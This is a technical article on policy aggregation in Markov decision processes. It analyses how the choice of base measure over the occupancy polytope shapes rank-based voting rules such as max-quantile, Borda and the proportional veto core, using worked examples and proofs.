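# How the choice of base measure over policies affects preference aggregation by volume

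## Ranking policies by the share of policy space they beat

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one policy, a standing rule for how to act in each situation, for several people who want different things. It arises in AI alignment when a system has to serve a group rather than a single user. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, proposed treating it as an election with the policies as candidates. Voting methods work from ordered lists, but the policies open to a system that acts over time form a continuum, which nobody can list. They therefore ranked a policy for each individual by the share of all possible policies that the individual likes less. A share of a continuum is defined only relative to a measure, which assigns a size to each part of the space. The measure used for the space of policies is called the base measure.

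### Policies as frequencies

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting over time. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the state that comes next. The usual version has one reward function, which attaches a number to every state-action pair. Here each individual i has a reward function R_i of their own, while the states, actions and probabilities are common to all. A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each available action. It is deterministic if every probability is 0 or 1, and stochastic otherwise. Individual i's return J_i(π) is the average reward per step, by R_i, that π earns in the long run. (In a second version early steps count for more than late ones; the mathematics is much the same.)

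Suppose a delivery van is, in any given hour, either at its depot or out on a round. At the depot there are two actions, to wait or to send the van out. Once out, it can only return, and it is back at the depot an hour later. A policy here is one number, the probability p of sending the van out whenever it is at the depot. The van never leaves at p = 0 and is out every second hour at p = 1. At p = 1/2 it is out a third of the time, because it spends an average of two hours at the depot for each hour out.

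These long-run proportions are called the policy's occupancy frequencies. The frequency d(s,a) is the share of all hours in which the system is in state s and takes action a. If the van is out on a round for a share y of the hours, the operator also spends a share y sending it, since each round needs one sending, and waiting takes up the remaining 1 − 2y. This gives y = p/(1 + p), which runs from 0 to 1/2, so the achievable frequencies form a line segment. With more states and actions, they form a higher-dimensional, flat-sided body called the occupancy polytope. Its defining conditions are all linear: no frequency is negative, the frequencies sum to 1, and the system enters each state as often as it leaves it.

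The reason for describing policies this way is that an individual's return is just the frequencies multiplied by the rewards and added up:

J_i(π) = Σ d(s,a) · R_i(s,a), summed over all states s and actions a.

A resident who gets a reward of 1 for every hour the van is out has return y, which is linear in the frequencies. In terms of the action probability p, the same return is the curve p/(1 + p). Because return is linear in the frequencies, the policies that an individual likes exactly as much as π lie on a flat slice through the polytope, and those the individual likes less lie on one side of it.

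Dividing d(s,a) by the total frequency of state s converts frequencies back into a policy. If the system never visits s, the division is undefined, and Alamdari and colleagues assign equal probabilities by convention. Randomizing between whole policies also stays within the polytope. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to never send the van or always send it. The expected share of hours out is 1/4, halfway along the segment, and the policy p = 1/3 produces the same frequencies without the initial coin toss. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a proof that, in general, every point of the polytope, including those that come from mixing policies at the start, can be realized by a policy that never changes over time. The corners of the polytope are the deterministic policies.

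### Why ranks and not rewards

Alamdari and colleagues reject the obvious way to aggregate, which is to add up the individuals' reward functions and find the best policy for the sum, because the result depends on the units. Suppose the resident gets 3 for each hour the van is out, and a neighbour who dislikes the traffic gets 2 for each hour it is at the depot. The summed return is 3y + 2(1 − y) = 2 + y, so the best policy is to send the van at every opportunity. Doubling the neighbour's rewards doesn't change what the neighbour wants, but the sum becomes 3y + 4(1 − y) = 4 − y, and the best policy is now to keep the van at the depot permanently.

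This is a problem when the units are meaningless, as they often are. Researchers commonly estimate a person's rewards by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make the person's observed behaviour optimal. Behaviour is the same under R_i and under any positive multiple of R_i plus a constant, so observing it cannot determine the scale. Alamdari and colleagues also raise an older doubt, from economics and moral philosophy, about whether one person's utility can be compared with another's at all.

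The argument is good against raw sums, but it does not by itself justify ranks. Rescaling each individual's returns to run from 0 for their worst policy to 1 for their best, then adding them, would also remove the units. That method assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for everyone. Other researchers accept comparisons of this sort and work with the magnitudes directly. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), for instance, is in part a tutorial on optimizing a social cost, built from each individual's separate costs, over the same occupancy frequencies. Using ranks requires a different assumption, that beating the same share of policies matters equally for everyone. How plausible this is depends on what the share is measured over.

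An ordinary election over only the deterministic policies would avoid the question, since they are finite in number, but in practice there are too many to rank. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2^100 deterministic policies, about 10^30. The election would also leave out every stochastic policy, and when two people want opposite things, a stochastic policy may be the only compromise available.

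### What a rank is

Let μ be a base measure, scaled so that the whole space of policies has size 1. The rank of a policy π for individual i is the share of policies that i likes no better than π:

F_i(π) = μ({π′ : J_i(π′) ≤ J_i(π)}).

F_i(π) is the probability that π does at least as well for individual i as a policy drawn at random from μ. Alamdari and colleagues take μ to be the volume measure, which is uniform on the occupancy polytope. It measures length if the polytope is a segment, area if it is a polygon, and volume in higher dimensions. Unless individual i is indifferent between all policies, the policies that tie with π have zero volume, so F_i(π) is also the probability that π does strictly better.

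In the van example, the resident's rank for a policy with round frequency y is 2y, the share of the segment from 0 to 1/2 that lies below y. The neighbour's rank is 1 − 2y. Each person's rank is linear in their return here, but only because the polytope is a segment. With a single state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle. Suppose an individual gets a reward of 1 from the first action and nothing from the others. The policies that use the first action more than half the time fill a small triangle at one corner, with sides half as long and therefore a quarter of the area. A policy that uses the action exactly half the time therefore has a rank of 3/4 for this individual, but gives only half of the best possible return. With eleven actions, a policy that uses the first action half the time still gives half of the best return, but its rank is above 0.999 because very little of the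 volume lies near any one corner. A policy can therefore rank above most of the policy space and still give a middling return.

### Four rules

Once every individual has a rank for every policy, the rules of voting theory can be applied. They are easiest to illustrate on a finite set, where the base measure can count policies. *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) presents an election with five voters and six options in which familiar principles of choice lead to different choices. Treating the options as six policies of equal weight gives the following ranks, in sixths, where 6 is an individual's favourite policy and 1 is the policy they like least.

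| Policy | Ind. 1 | Ind. 2 | Ind. 3 | Ind. 4 | Ind. 5 | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| b | 5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 23 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| d | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| e | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| f | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

The max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest rank among the individuals is as high as possible. In the table, a and d tie, since each has a lowest rank of 2/6 and every other policy is somebody's worst. The rule comes from work by Babichenko and colleagues on dividing indivisible goods, in which an allocation is fair to a person to the extent that it beats a randomly drawn allocation. Alamdari and colleagues describe a "q-quantile fair" policy as one in each individual's "top q-fraction" of policies, but their formula requires F_i(π) ≥ q, so that the policy beats at least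 a share q. For q = 0.9, this means the top 10% of policies, not the top 90% as the phrase suggests. The formula, unlike the phrase, fits the rest of their theory. Under the formula, with the volume measure, some policy always gives every individual a rank of at least 1/e, about 0.37.

The Borda rule selects the policy with the highest sum of ranks. Here that is b, with a sum of 23/6, even though b is the worst policy for individual 3. Two individuals with exactly opposite preferences, like the resident and the neighbour, cancel out because their ranks for any policy add up to 1, so all positions of the van tie.

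Under approval by rank, each individual approves of every policy whose rank is at least a threshold α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. At α = 1, each individual approves only of their favourite, and c wins with three approvals out of five. At α = 5/6, each also approves of their second choice, and b wins with four.

The proportional veto core rules policies out rather than searching for a single best one. A group holding x% of the individuals may veto x% of the policies by measure, and the core consists of the policies that no group can block. A group blocks π if there is a set of policies that every member prefers to π and the group can veto everything outside that set. With five individuals and six policies, k individuals can veto k policies. Individuals 1, 2, 3 and 4 can therefore each block the policy at the bottom of their own list, which removes f, e, b and c. Policy d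 is nobody's worst, but individuals 2, 4 and 5 all prefer a, b and f to it and can together veto the other three policies, so they block d and the core contains only a.

So the same table of ranks yields c, b, a tie between a and d, or a alone, depending on the rule. Much of voting theory concerns the choice of rule, and Kondratev and Ianovski use the example to show that rules confined to the veto core must sometimes depart from both majority rule and Borda-type scoring. The table itself went unquestioned because counting six policies seems to need no justification.

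On a continuous space, the definition of the core includes a small tolerance ε. A group of k out of n individuals blocks π if they all prefer every policy in some set of measure at least 1 − k/n + ε to π. A simple procedure always finds an unblocked policy. The individuals take turns removing the part of the remaining space they like least, and each removes slightly less than 1/n of the whole, so some policies remain at the end. Suppose a group of k could block one of these remaining policies with a set B that they all prefer to it. None of them can have removed any part of B, since each removed only policies no better for them than the remaining one. Together they removed nearly k/n of the space, all of it outside B, so the measure of B is at most slightly above 1 − k/n, which is less than the group needs to block.

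The resulting guarantee is weak for a lone individual and strong for a united group. One person among a hundred is guaranteed a rank of about 1/100. If seventy of the hundred have identical preferences, a policy in the core has a rank of about 0.7 or better for all seventy.

### From vetoes to volumes

The veto core is the oldest of these ideas to address minorities, and ranking by volume began with it. *Computing the Proportional Veto Core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2021) traces it to a procedure that Mueller described in 1978 for deciding on a public good. The options are the status quo and one proposal from each voter, and the voters take turns striking off the option they like least until one remains. The procedure works only when there is exactly one more option than voters, and its outcome can depend on who goes first. In *The proportional veto principle*, Moulin (1981) gave the veto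 to groups instead of individuals, so that larger groups could veto more options. This made the idea workable for any number of voters and options and removed the dependence on the order of the voters.

Moulin also argued for strict proportionality. The core, the set of unblocked options, grows if groups have less veto power than their proportional share, but if they have more, every option is blocked in some elections. Proportional power gives the smallest core that is never empty. This core can still be large. Ianovski and Kondratev found that with many voters and random preferences, it contains about half the options on average, so a second rule has to choose among them.

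Moulin worked with a finite list of options, so he could find a share of them by counting. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to a continuum. In federated learning, several parties with private data train one machine-learning model together, and a model that is accurate on one party's data may be poor on another's. The paper defines a model's rank for a party as the share of all possible models, by volume, that the party likes no better than that model. It uses ranks because guarantees in terms of utility can fail completely. In its example, the models are the points between 0 and 1. One party gets positive utility only from a small interval at the left end and the other only from a small interval at the right end, so every model gives at least one party zero utility.

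Ranks do provide a guarantee in that example, though not a very meaningful one. If each sliver takes up a tenth of the line, a model in the middle has rank 0.9 for both parties because it ties with nine tenths of all models at zero utility. Returns are linear on the occupancy polytope, so they have no flat stretches of this kind. This is one way in which policies suit the method better than neural networks do.

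Ray Chaudhury and colleagues note briefly that their definition works with any finite measure, and that they use ordinary volume to keep the presentation simple. The turn-taking argument supports this, since it needs only a measure that individuals can cut into slices of the right size. A proof that the core is never empty is therefore not a reason to prefer volume to another measure.

Their algorithm uses a different base measure. Nobody can compute volumes in the space of all settings of a large neural network, so the algorithm starts from one jointly trained model, and each party draws further models at random along the direction in which its utility improves fastest. The union of these samples stands in for the whole space, and the parties take turns removing models from it. On a standard set of small images, with 100 parties whose data differed little, the method produced a model with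 a rank of at least 0.95 for every party, compared with 0.88 for plain averaging. But these are ranks within the sample (with the competing models added), and the sample clusters around a single starting point in directions determined by the parties' preferences, so a rank of 0.95 is very weak evidence of the share of all possible models that the chosen model beats.

Alamdari and colleagues took the volumetric definition from this work and applied it to policies, whose occupancy polytope has a manageable shape. Later papers have mostly kept the same defaults. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) counts options when there are finitely many and uses volume when they form a polytope. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) treats the measure more explicitly as a choice. It defines the core relative to an arbitrary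 probability distribution, in this case over text statements, and recovers Moulin's version as the special case of equal weights on a finite list.

Giving every policy equal weight seems neutral when the list of policies is finite, but a continuum has no such obvious default. In the van example, the policy of sending the van with probability 1/2 has a rank of 2/3 for the resident under the volume measure, which is uniform in the frequency y. The same policy has a rank of 1/2 under the per-state uniform measure, which draws the action probabilities in each state uniformly and independently, making every value of p equally likely. The ranks differ even though the van makes the same rounds and the resident likes them equally well in both cases. All four rules start from ranks, but none specifies which measure to use to compute them.

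## How a change of measure changes the collective choice

Changing the base measure changes the ranks, but it never reverses any individual's ordering of two policies. The rank F_i(π) depends on π only through the return J_i(π), and it never falls as the return rises. If the measure has full support, meaning it gives some weight to every region of policy space, however small, a higher return always gives a strictly higher rank. Without full support, two policies with different returns can have the same rank.

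So F_i is the individual's own utility scale, stretched in some places and compressed in others. This makes no difference for one person alone, because utility of this kind is what economists call ordinal. Any strictly increasing transformation of the utility function represents the same preferences, and the size of the difference between two of its values has no meaning (*On the notion of measurable utility*, 2023).

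Mathematical economists defined an option's utility as the measure of the set of options worse than it long before anyone used this method to aggregate policies. They wanted to show that numbers can represent a preference ordering over a continuum, and to find when those numbers vary continuously with the options, the subject of Neuefeind's *On continuous utility* (1972). *Time functions as utilities* (Minguzzi 2009) describes a construction by the economist Sondermann, who put a measure on the set of options and built an increasing function from it. The physicist Geroch had done the same in relativity, defining the "time" of an event as the measure of the set of events in its past. According to Minguzzi, the two fields independently arrived at similar conditions on the measure.

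In both of those uses, only the order of the numbers matters, so any measure that meets the conditions will do. Policy aggregation also compares the numbers between people. The max-quantile and Borda rules both treat a rank of 0.7 for one person as equal to a rank of 0.7 for another. Choosing a base measure therefore means deciding which of one person's returns count as equal to which of another's. Alamdari and colleagues adopted ranks partly to avoid comparing people's utilities, but choosing the measure still involves that comparison.

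The measure matters only where people disagree, because if everyone prefers one policy to another, everyone also ranks it higher under every measure with full support. Approval at the threshold α = 1, where each individual approves only of their favourite policies, does not depend on the measure either.

### The branching example

Consider a system that works in rounds of two steps, going Left or Right in the first. The second step has only one option after Left but k options after Right, and nobody cares which of the k the system picks. For example, Left might leave a lamp off, and Right might turn it on in one of k shades that look the same to everyone. One individual wants Left and the other wants Right. Let r be the probability of Right.

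A policy's occupancy frequencies reduce to k + 1 shares that add up to 1: the share of rounds that go Left and the share that go to each version of Right. The possible combinations form a simplex, which is a segment if k = 1, a triangle if k = 2, a tetrahedron if k = 3, and the higher-dimensional equivalent for larger k. The policies that go Right with probability at most r fill a smaller copy of this simplex at the Left corner, with sides r times as long and r^k times the volume. Under the volume measure, a policy with Right-probability r therefore has rank r^k for the individual who wants Right and 1 − r^k for the individual who wants Left.

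The max-quantile rule selects the policy at which the two ranks are equal. That requires r^k = 1/2, or r = 2^(−1/k).

Under the per-state uniform measure, the rule instead selects r = 0.5 for every k. This measure draws r uniformly between 0 and 1 and draws the probabilities of the versions separately, so the number of versions has no effect on r, and the ranks are r and 1 − r.

| Versions of Right (k) | Rank of an even split for the person who wants Right, by volume | Right-probability selected, volume measure | Right-probability selected, per-state uniform measure |
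|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.933 | 0.5 |

With ten versions, an even split ranks in the bottom thousandth of policies under the volume measure for the person who wants Right, because nearly all the volume lies close to the face of the simplex where the system always goes Right. The rule has to choose a policy that goes Right 93% of the time to reach the middle of that person's ranking. The only difference from k = 1 is that the second step has nine more options, which both people regard as the same.

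The effect can be larger in larger groups. Suppose that a share x of the population wants Right and the rest want Left. Those who want Right can block any policy with r^k noticeably below x, and those who want Left can block any policy with r^k noticeably above x. The proportional veto core therefore contains only policies with r very close to x^(1/k). If 10% of people want Right, they get it 10% of the time under the per-state uniform measure and 79% of the time under the volume measure with ten versions. If instead 10% want Left, they get it about 1% of the time under the volume measure. The proportional veto core is meant to protect minorities in proportion to their size, but under the volume measure it protects these two equally sized minorities very unequally.

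Changing the measure does not change the Borda rule's choice in this example. The sum of ranks is the number of people times a weighted average of r^k and 1 − r^k, so the larger camp gets everything it wants under any measure with full support. With more than two things to want, the choice can depend on the measure.

### Counting deterministic policies instead

The problem arises even without a continuum. Counting deterministic policies doesn't settle how much of policy space belongs to Left and how much to Right, because there are two ways to count.

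A complete rule specifies an action in every state, including states that the system never reaches when it follows the rule. In the branching example, a complete rule specifies whether to go Left or Right and which of the k versions to use after Right. This gives 2k rules, half of which go Left. The k rules that go Left differ only in what the system would do after going Right, so they all produce the same observable behaviour. Counting distinct behaviours instead of complete rules gives one for Left and k for Right.

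The second count gives the polytope's number of corners. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the corners correspond to the frequencies that deterministic policies induce, and rules that induce the same frequencies share a corner. The branching simplex therefore has k + 1 corners, not 2k. In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) prove that if the system visits every state under every policy, the corners and other faces of the polytope match those of the set of complete rules one to one. Without that condition, several faces of the set of rules can correspond to a single face of the polytope.

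This makes the count of behaviours sensitive to tiny changes in behaviour. If the system slips once in a million rounds and goes Right when its policy called for Left, the choice of version always matters a little. All 2k rules then produce different frequencies, and for k = 10 the count jumps from 1 against 10 to 10 against 10. Under the volume measure, the ranks stay almost exactly the same, because the slip removes only a tiny region at the Left corner of the simplex.

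The two counts also lead the max-quantile rule to different outcomes. With equal weight on distinct behaviours and k of at least 2, always going Right has rank 1 for the person who wants it. It has rank k/(k + 1) for the other person, because all k behaviours that go Right tie with it and a rank includes ties. Every other policy has rank 1/(k + 1) for the person who wants Right, so the rule selects always going Right. With equal weight on complete rules, every policy's lowest rank across the two people is 1/2, so all policies tie under the max-quantile rule.

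Weights on rewards raise the same difficulty. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how to infer what one expert wants when many reward functions fit the expert's behaviour equally well. An earlier method gives equal weight to every reward function whose entries lie between −1 and 1. They show that this weighting, which they grant looks natural and uninformative, is "biased in the space of policies", meaning that reward functions drawn at random make some deterministic policies optimal more often than others.

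In the branching example, suppose that only the k + 1 final outcomes carry rewards, drawn independently from the same range, so each outcome is equally likely to be the best. A complete rule that goes Right to a particular version is optimal with probability 1/(k + 1). A complete rule that goes Left is optimal only if Left is the best outcome and the rule names the best of the unused versions, which has probability 1/(k(k + 1)). Lazzati and Metelli replace the box of rewards with a set in which every deterministic policy is optimal equally often. This removes the bias as they define it, but their definition counts complete rules, which presupposes that Left and Right should be optimal equally often.

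### Converting one measure into another

The branching example is simple enough to solve by looking at its shape. For a general Markov decision process, a formula gives the weight that the volume measure assigns to each policy, compared with the per-state uniform measure. It is easiest to derive in the discounted version of the model, where each step counts γ times as much as the step before it, with γ between 0 and 1. Write d(s) for the total frequency of state s, m(s) for the number of actions available there, and P_π for the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under policy π. Then, in action-probability coordinates, the volume measure has density proportional to

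∏ d(s)^(m(s) − 1) / det(I − γP_π), with the product taken over all states s.

Here I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, the factor by which a matrix multiplies volumes. The derivation calculates how much volume a small patch of action probabilities takes up in the polytope.

Moving a little probability from one action to another in a single state s affects the frequencies both directly and indirectly. The direct effect is proportional to d(s), since the change matters only when the system is in s. The indirect effect arises because the new action leads to different states, where the system takes further actions. Müller and Montúfar calculate the total effect by multiplying the direct effect by the inverse of I − γP, where P now gives the probabilities of moving between state-action pairs. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) identify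 this inverse with the successor representation, a table of the discounted number of future visits to each state-action pair from each starting pair.

The numerator of the formula comes from the direct effects. The m(s) action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so m(s) − 1 of them can vary freely. Each free probability contributes a factor of d(s), so the state contributes d(s)^(m(s) − 1).

The denominator comes from the indirect effects. The inverse matrix multiplies volumes by 1/det(I − γP), but it acts on all possible changes in frequency, including those that no change in the policy could produce. Correcting for these requires a further factor. Applying I − γP to any change in frequencies and summing over the actions in each state gives the inflow-and-outflow condition that defines the polytope, which does not depend on the policy. The correction is therefore the same constant for every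 policy, and it disappears when the density is scaled to a total of 1. The determinant is the same whether P describes moves between state-action pairs or between states, which gives the formula.

In the branching example, the first choice has the same frequency under every policy, so it contributes only a constant. The state after Left has a single action and contributes nothing. The state after Right has k actions and a frequency proportional to r, so it contributes r^(k − 1). The determinant is 1 − γ² for every policy because a round always takes two steps. So the density is proportional to r^(k − 1), and integrating it from 0 to r gives the rank r^k found earlier.

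The delivery van example tests the role of the determinant, because the length of the van's cycle depends on the policy. The van starts at the depot, where the policy chooses between two actions and sends the van out with probability p. The depot's frequency is 1/(1 + γp) and the determinant is (1 − γ)(1 + γp), so the density is proportional to 1/(1 + γp)². As γ approaches 1 and long-run averages replace discounted ones, this becomes 1/(1 + p)², which is the derivative of the round frequency p/(1 + p) with respect to p. In this limit, the volume measure gives four times as much weight to policies near "never send the van" as to policies near "always send it".

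Compared with drawing action probabilities uniformly, the volume measure gives more weight to policies that spend time in states with many actions. If every state has the same number of actions, the numerator is largest when the system divides its time evenly between the states. The determinant adds weight to policies under which the system soon returns to a state it was just in. To see this, write 1/det(I − γP_π) as the exponential of a sum over t = 1, 2, 3, …, where the term for t is γ^t/t times the sum, over all states, of the probability of being back in that state after t steps. A van that waits at the depot, for example, is back in the same state after one step.

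Both tilts come from how the environment is laid out and how finely the modeler divided up the actions, not from what people want. "Uniform" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the coordinates, as in Bertrand's puzzle about drawing a random chord of a circle.

The difference can be large in practice. Alamdari and colleagues test their rules on a model of five warehouses, each of which can be normal, risky or the site of an incident. An inspector can visit one warehouse at a time or none, so there are 243 states with six actions each. Halving the time spent in just one state, with everything else equal, divides the density by 2⁵, or 32.

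Computing exact volumes in so many dimensions is slow, so in the experiments each F_i was estimated by fitting a smooth curve to the returns of 500,000 random policies. The paper does not specify how these policies were drawn. If the method was to choose random action probabilities in every state, which is the simplest option, the estimated ranks approximate the per-state uniform measure rather than volume. For any policy better than all 500,000 in the sample, the estimated rank depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve, and a good compromise among several people could easily be such a policy.

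### Any compromise between two people is possible

The volume measure and the per-state uniform measure are two of infinitely many possible base measures. When two individuals have exactly opposite preferences, the max-quantile rule selects the median policy. Half of the base measure's weight lies on policies that one individual likes less than the median, and half on policies that the other likes less, so whoever chooses the measure can put the median anywhere.

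In the branching example, some base measure makes the rule select any given target r* strictly between 0 and 1. One such measure spreads half of the weight evenly over the policies with a Right-probability below r*, and the other half evenly over those above it. This measure has full support, and both individuals give r* a rank of exactly 1/2, so the rule selects it. Simpler families of measures cover the same range. If the density of r is proportional to r^(c − 1), the selected policy is 2^(−1/c), which takes every value between 0 and 1 as c runs over the positive numbers. The volume measure is the case where c is the number of versions of Right. A target of 0.99 needs c = 69, so the volume measure reaches it in a model with 69 indistinguishable versions of Right.

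For two people, the max-quantile rule can select only Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those where no other policy is better for one person without being worse for the other. The choice of measure can make the rule select any such policy π that is neither person's favourite, even if the two people's preferences are not exact opposites. Since π is neither person's favourite, some policies are better than π for the first person and some are better for the second, but none is better for both. We can choose a measure with full support that gives these two sets equal weight, so that π has the same rank for both people. Any policy that raises one person's rank must then lower the other's, so the rule selects π.

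This resembles the problem with adding up rewards, where doubling the neighbour's numbers moved the van from one extreme to the other, but it is less serious. With summed rewards, each person has a separate arbitrary scale, and anyone who can inflate their own scale benefits from doing so. With ranks, a single measure applies to everyone, and nobody can improve their position by rescaling their rewards. The designer can also fix the measure before learning what anyone wants. But someone still has to choose the measure, and two people who disagree about the policy have good reason to disagree about that choice too.

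### Saturation when there are many actions

With many actions, the volume measure compresses most of each person's utility scale into a narrow band of ranks near the top, as in the earlier example with eleven actions. With a single state and 100 actions, a policy that uses a person's only rewarded action with probability x has rank 1 − (1 − x)^99 for that person.

| Probability of the favourite action | Share of the best possible return | Rank by volume |
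|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.630 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.99997 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A policy that takes the favourite action with 5% probability beats more than 99% of all policies. Raising that probability to 100% multiplies the return by twenty but raises the rank by only 0.006. The Borda rule uses only ranks, so it gives the two policies almost the same score.

This changes how the Borda rule treats a majority. Suppose that 99 people want action a and one person wants action b. If a and b are the only actions, each person's rank for a policy is the probability it gives to the action they want, and the rule always plays a. Now add 98 actions that nobody wants. The sum of ranks is then highest when b has a probability of about 49%, because giving b that much barely lowers the ranks of the other 99 people. The 98 new actions have zero probability in the chosen policy and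 affect the result only by adding volume. Raising b's probability from 0 to 5% adds 0.994 to the sum, and raising it further to 49% adds only another 0.006. Voting theorists know a related weakness of the ordinary Borda rule, which candidates can exploit by entering near-copies of themselves.

The majority wins again under another measure with full support, which puts 99% of its weight evenly on policies that mix only *a* and *b* and spreads the remaining 1% over the whole simplex. Ranks are then close to the probabilities themselves, and the Borda rule always plays *a*. The Borda rule therefore depends on the measure, like the other rules, although the branching example did not show this.

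Switching to the per-state uniform measure does not reduce the saturation, because with a single state it is the same as the volume measure. Some saturation is unavoidable under any measure that treats the 100 actions alike. By symmetry, the average probability of each action is then 1%, so at most a fifth of the weight can lie on policies that give a particular action 5% or more. A 5% chance of one's favourite therefore has a rank of at least 0.8 under every such measure, far above 0.05. Under the volume measure, its rank is 0.994.

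Saturation affects people differently depending on the form of their preferences. Under the policy that uses all 100 actions equally, a person who wants one particular action gets 1% of their best possible return and a rank of 0.63. A person who objects to one particular action, and is happy with any of the other 99, gets 99% of their best possible return but a rank of 0.37. The max-quantile rule therefore counts the second person as worse off. Somebody who trusts ranks more than returns could accept this, since most policies use the hated action less than 1% of the time. But whose complaint is greater is still a substantive judgement, and here it follows from the choice of measure.

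The same asymmetry affects the proof by Alamdari and colleagues that their guarantee, a rank of at least 1/e (about 0.37) for everyone, cannot be improved. Their example has as many individuals as actions, and each individual wants a different action. But by their formula, equal probabilities give each individual a rank of about 0.63. The example works if each individual instead objects to a different action, so the guarantee is still the best possible.

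Saturation may also explain one of Alamdari and colleagues' experimental results. They measured inequality between individuals' returns with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. With five individuals who each cared about one warehouse, the index was 0.019 for the max-quantile rule, 0.023 for the Borda rule and 0.439 for the policy that maximizes summed rewards. With ten individuals who cared about random sets of warehouses, the indices were 0.063, 0.103 and 0.202. They remark that the Borda rule tends to produce fair outcomes although nobody designed it to.

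They also prove that, by volume, each person's rank rises more and more slowly with return once the return passes its most common value among all policies. In that range, a small gain in return adds more to the rank of a person with a lower return than to that of a person with a higher one, which can lead a rule that maximizes the sum of ranks to spread returns more evenly. The base measure determines where this slowdown begins and how sharp it is. Some of the fairness attributed to the Borda rule in the experiments may therefore come from the base measure.

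## The case for volume on the occupancy polytope

Alamdari and colleagues give one practical reason for measuring sets of policies by volume. Nobody can rank exponentially many deterministic policies, but a computer can estimate the volume of a polytope. They do not argue that volume is the right measure, and they use "measure" and "volume" interchangeably. A better argument starts from the fact, which they use throughout, that returns are linear in the occupancy frequencies.

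### Descriptions that keep returns linear

The operator of the delivery van could describe a policy by the share of hours the van is out, by the number of rounds it makes in a week, or by the share of hours it spends at the depot. A uniform measure on any of these gives the same ranks. The operator could also use the average time between departures, but that ranges from two hours to infinity, so no uniform distribution over it exists. The resident's return is a straight line when plotted against any of the first three descriptions.

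Every description of policies that keeps returns linear gives the same volume measure, up to a constant factor. Let D be the dimension of the occupancy polytope, and suppose that another list of D numbers describes policies and that every possible individual's return is still linear in them, apart from an added constant. Each frequency d(s,a) is itself the return of a person who gets 1 when the system takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. So each frequency must also be linear in the new numbers, apart from a constant. The change of description is then an affine map, which multiplies every volume by the same factor. Ranks are ratios of volumes, so they stay the same. The action probabilities do not keep returns linear, and Milosevic and Scherf call the map from a policy's parameters to its frequencies "highly non-convex".

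Lotteries lead to the same class of descriptions. A single coin toss at the start between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, and everyone values the lottery at the corresponding average of the two returns. A coin toss at every visit to a state weights the policies differently. If the operator sends the van with probability 1/2 each time, half of the decisions are to send it, but sending takes two hours and waiting takes one, so two thirds of the hours go to the cycles in which the van leaves. The policy has the same frequencies as a single toss at the start that picks "always send" with probability 2/3. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* uses this kind of division into cycles to prove that a policy that randomizes is never a corner of the polytope. Finite mixtures of deterministic policies also suffice in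 processes that run until they stop, the subject of *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

The straight lines of the polytope reflect how people value gambles between policies, and they are the same for every reward function. That is a good reason to describe policies by their occupancy frequencies, but it doesn't by itself justify spreading weight evenly over the polytope, since an uneven density is just as easy to define in these coordinates.

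If we make the further assumption that adding the same change in frequencies to every policy in a small set never alters the set's size, the measure has to be volume, up to a scale factor. The reason for assuming this is that such a shift changes an individual's returns from all the policies in the set by the same amount, whatever the individual wants, so the differences between those returns stay the same. The assumption is reasonable but not compelling, because somebody who thinks that raising a frequency from 1% to 2% is a bigger change than raising it from 50% to 51% will reject it. Milosevic and Scherf hold that the occupancy space is the right place to judge how far a policy has moved, because objectives depend on a policy only through its frequencies, but they recommend a curved geometry for that space.

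### A guarantee for everyone

The strongest mathematical result in favour of volume guarantees that some policy has a rank of at least 1/e, about 0.37, for every individual, however many individuals there are and whatever they want. The proof uses the policy at the polytope's centroid, the average of all its points. As *A general functional version of Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) notes, any affine map sends the centroid of the original polytope to the centroid of the new one, so the centroid represents the same policy in every description that keeps returns linear.

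The guarantee follows from Grünbaum's 1960 proof that a flat cut through the centroid of a D-dimensional convex body leaves at least (D/(D+1))^D of the volume on each side. *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof, which goes as follows for policies.

Let F(v) be the share of the polytope's volume where individual i's return is at most v. Consider the part with returns up to u and the part with returns up to w. Because the polytope is convex, it contains every midpoint between a point in one part and a point in the other, and the returns at these midpoints are at most (u + w)/2. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the D-th root of the volume of this set of midpoints is at least the average of the D-th roots of the two parts' volumes. Hence F^(1/D) is a concave function of the return.

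Because returns are linear, the centroid gives individual i the average return over all policies. F^(1/D) is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the centroid's return is at least its average over random policies. A random policy's rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so its D-th root averages D/(D+1). The centroid's rank for individual i is therefore at least (D/(D+1))^D, which is 1/2 for D = 1 and falls towards 1/e as D grows.

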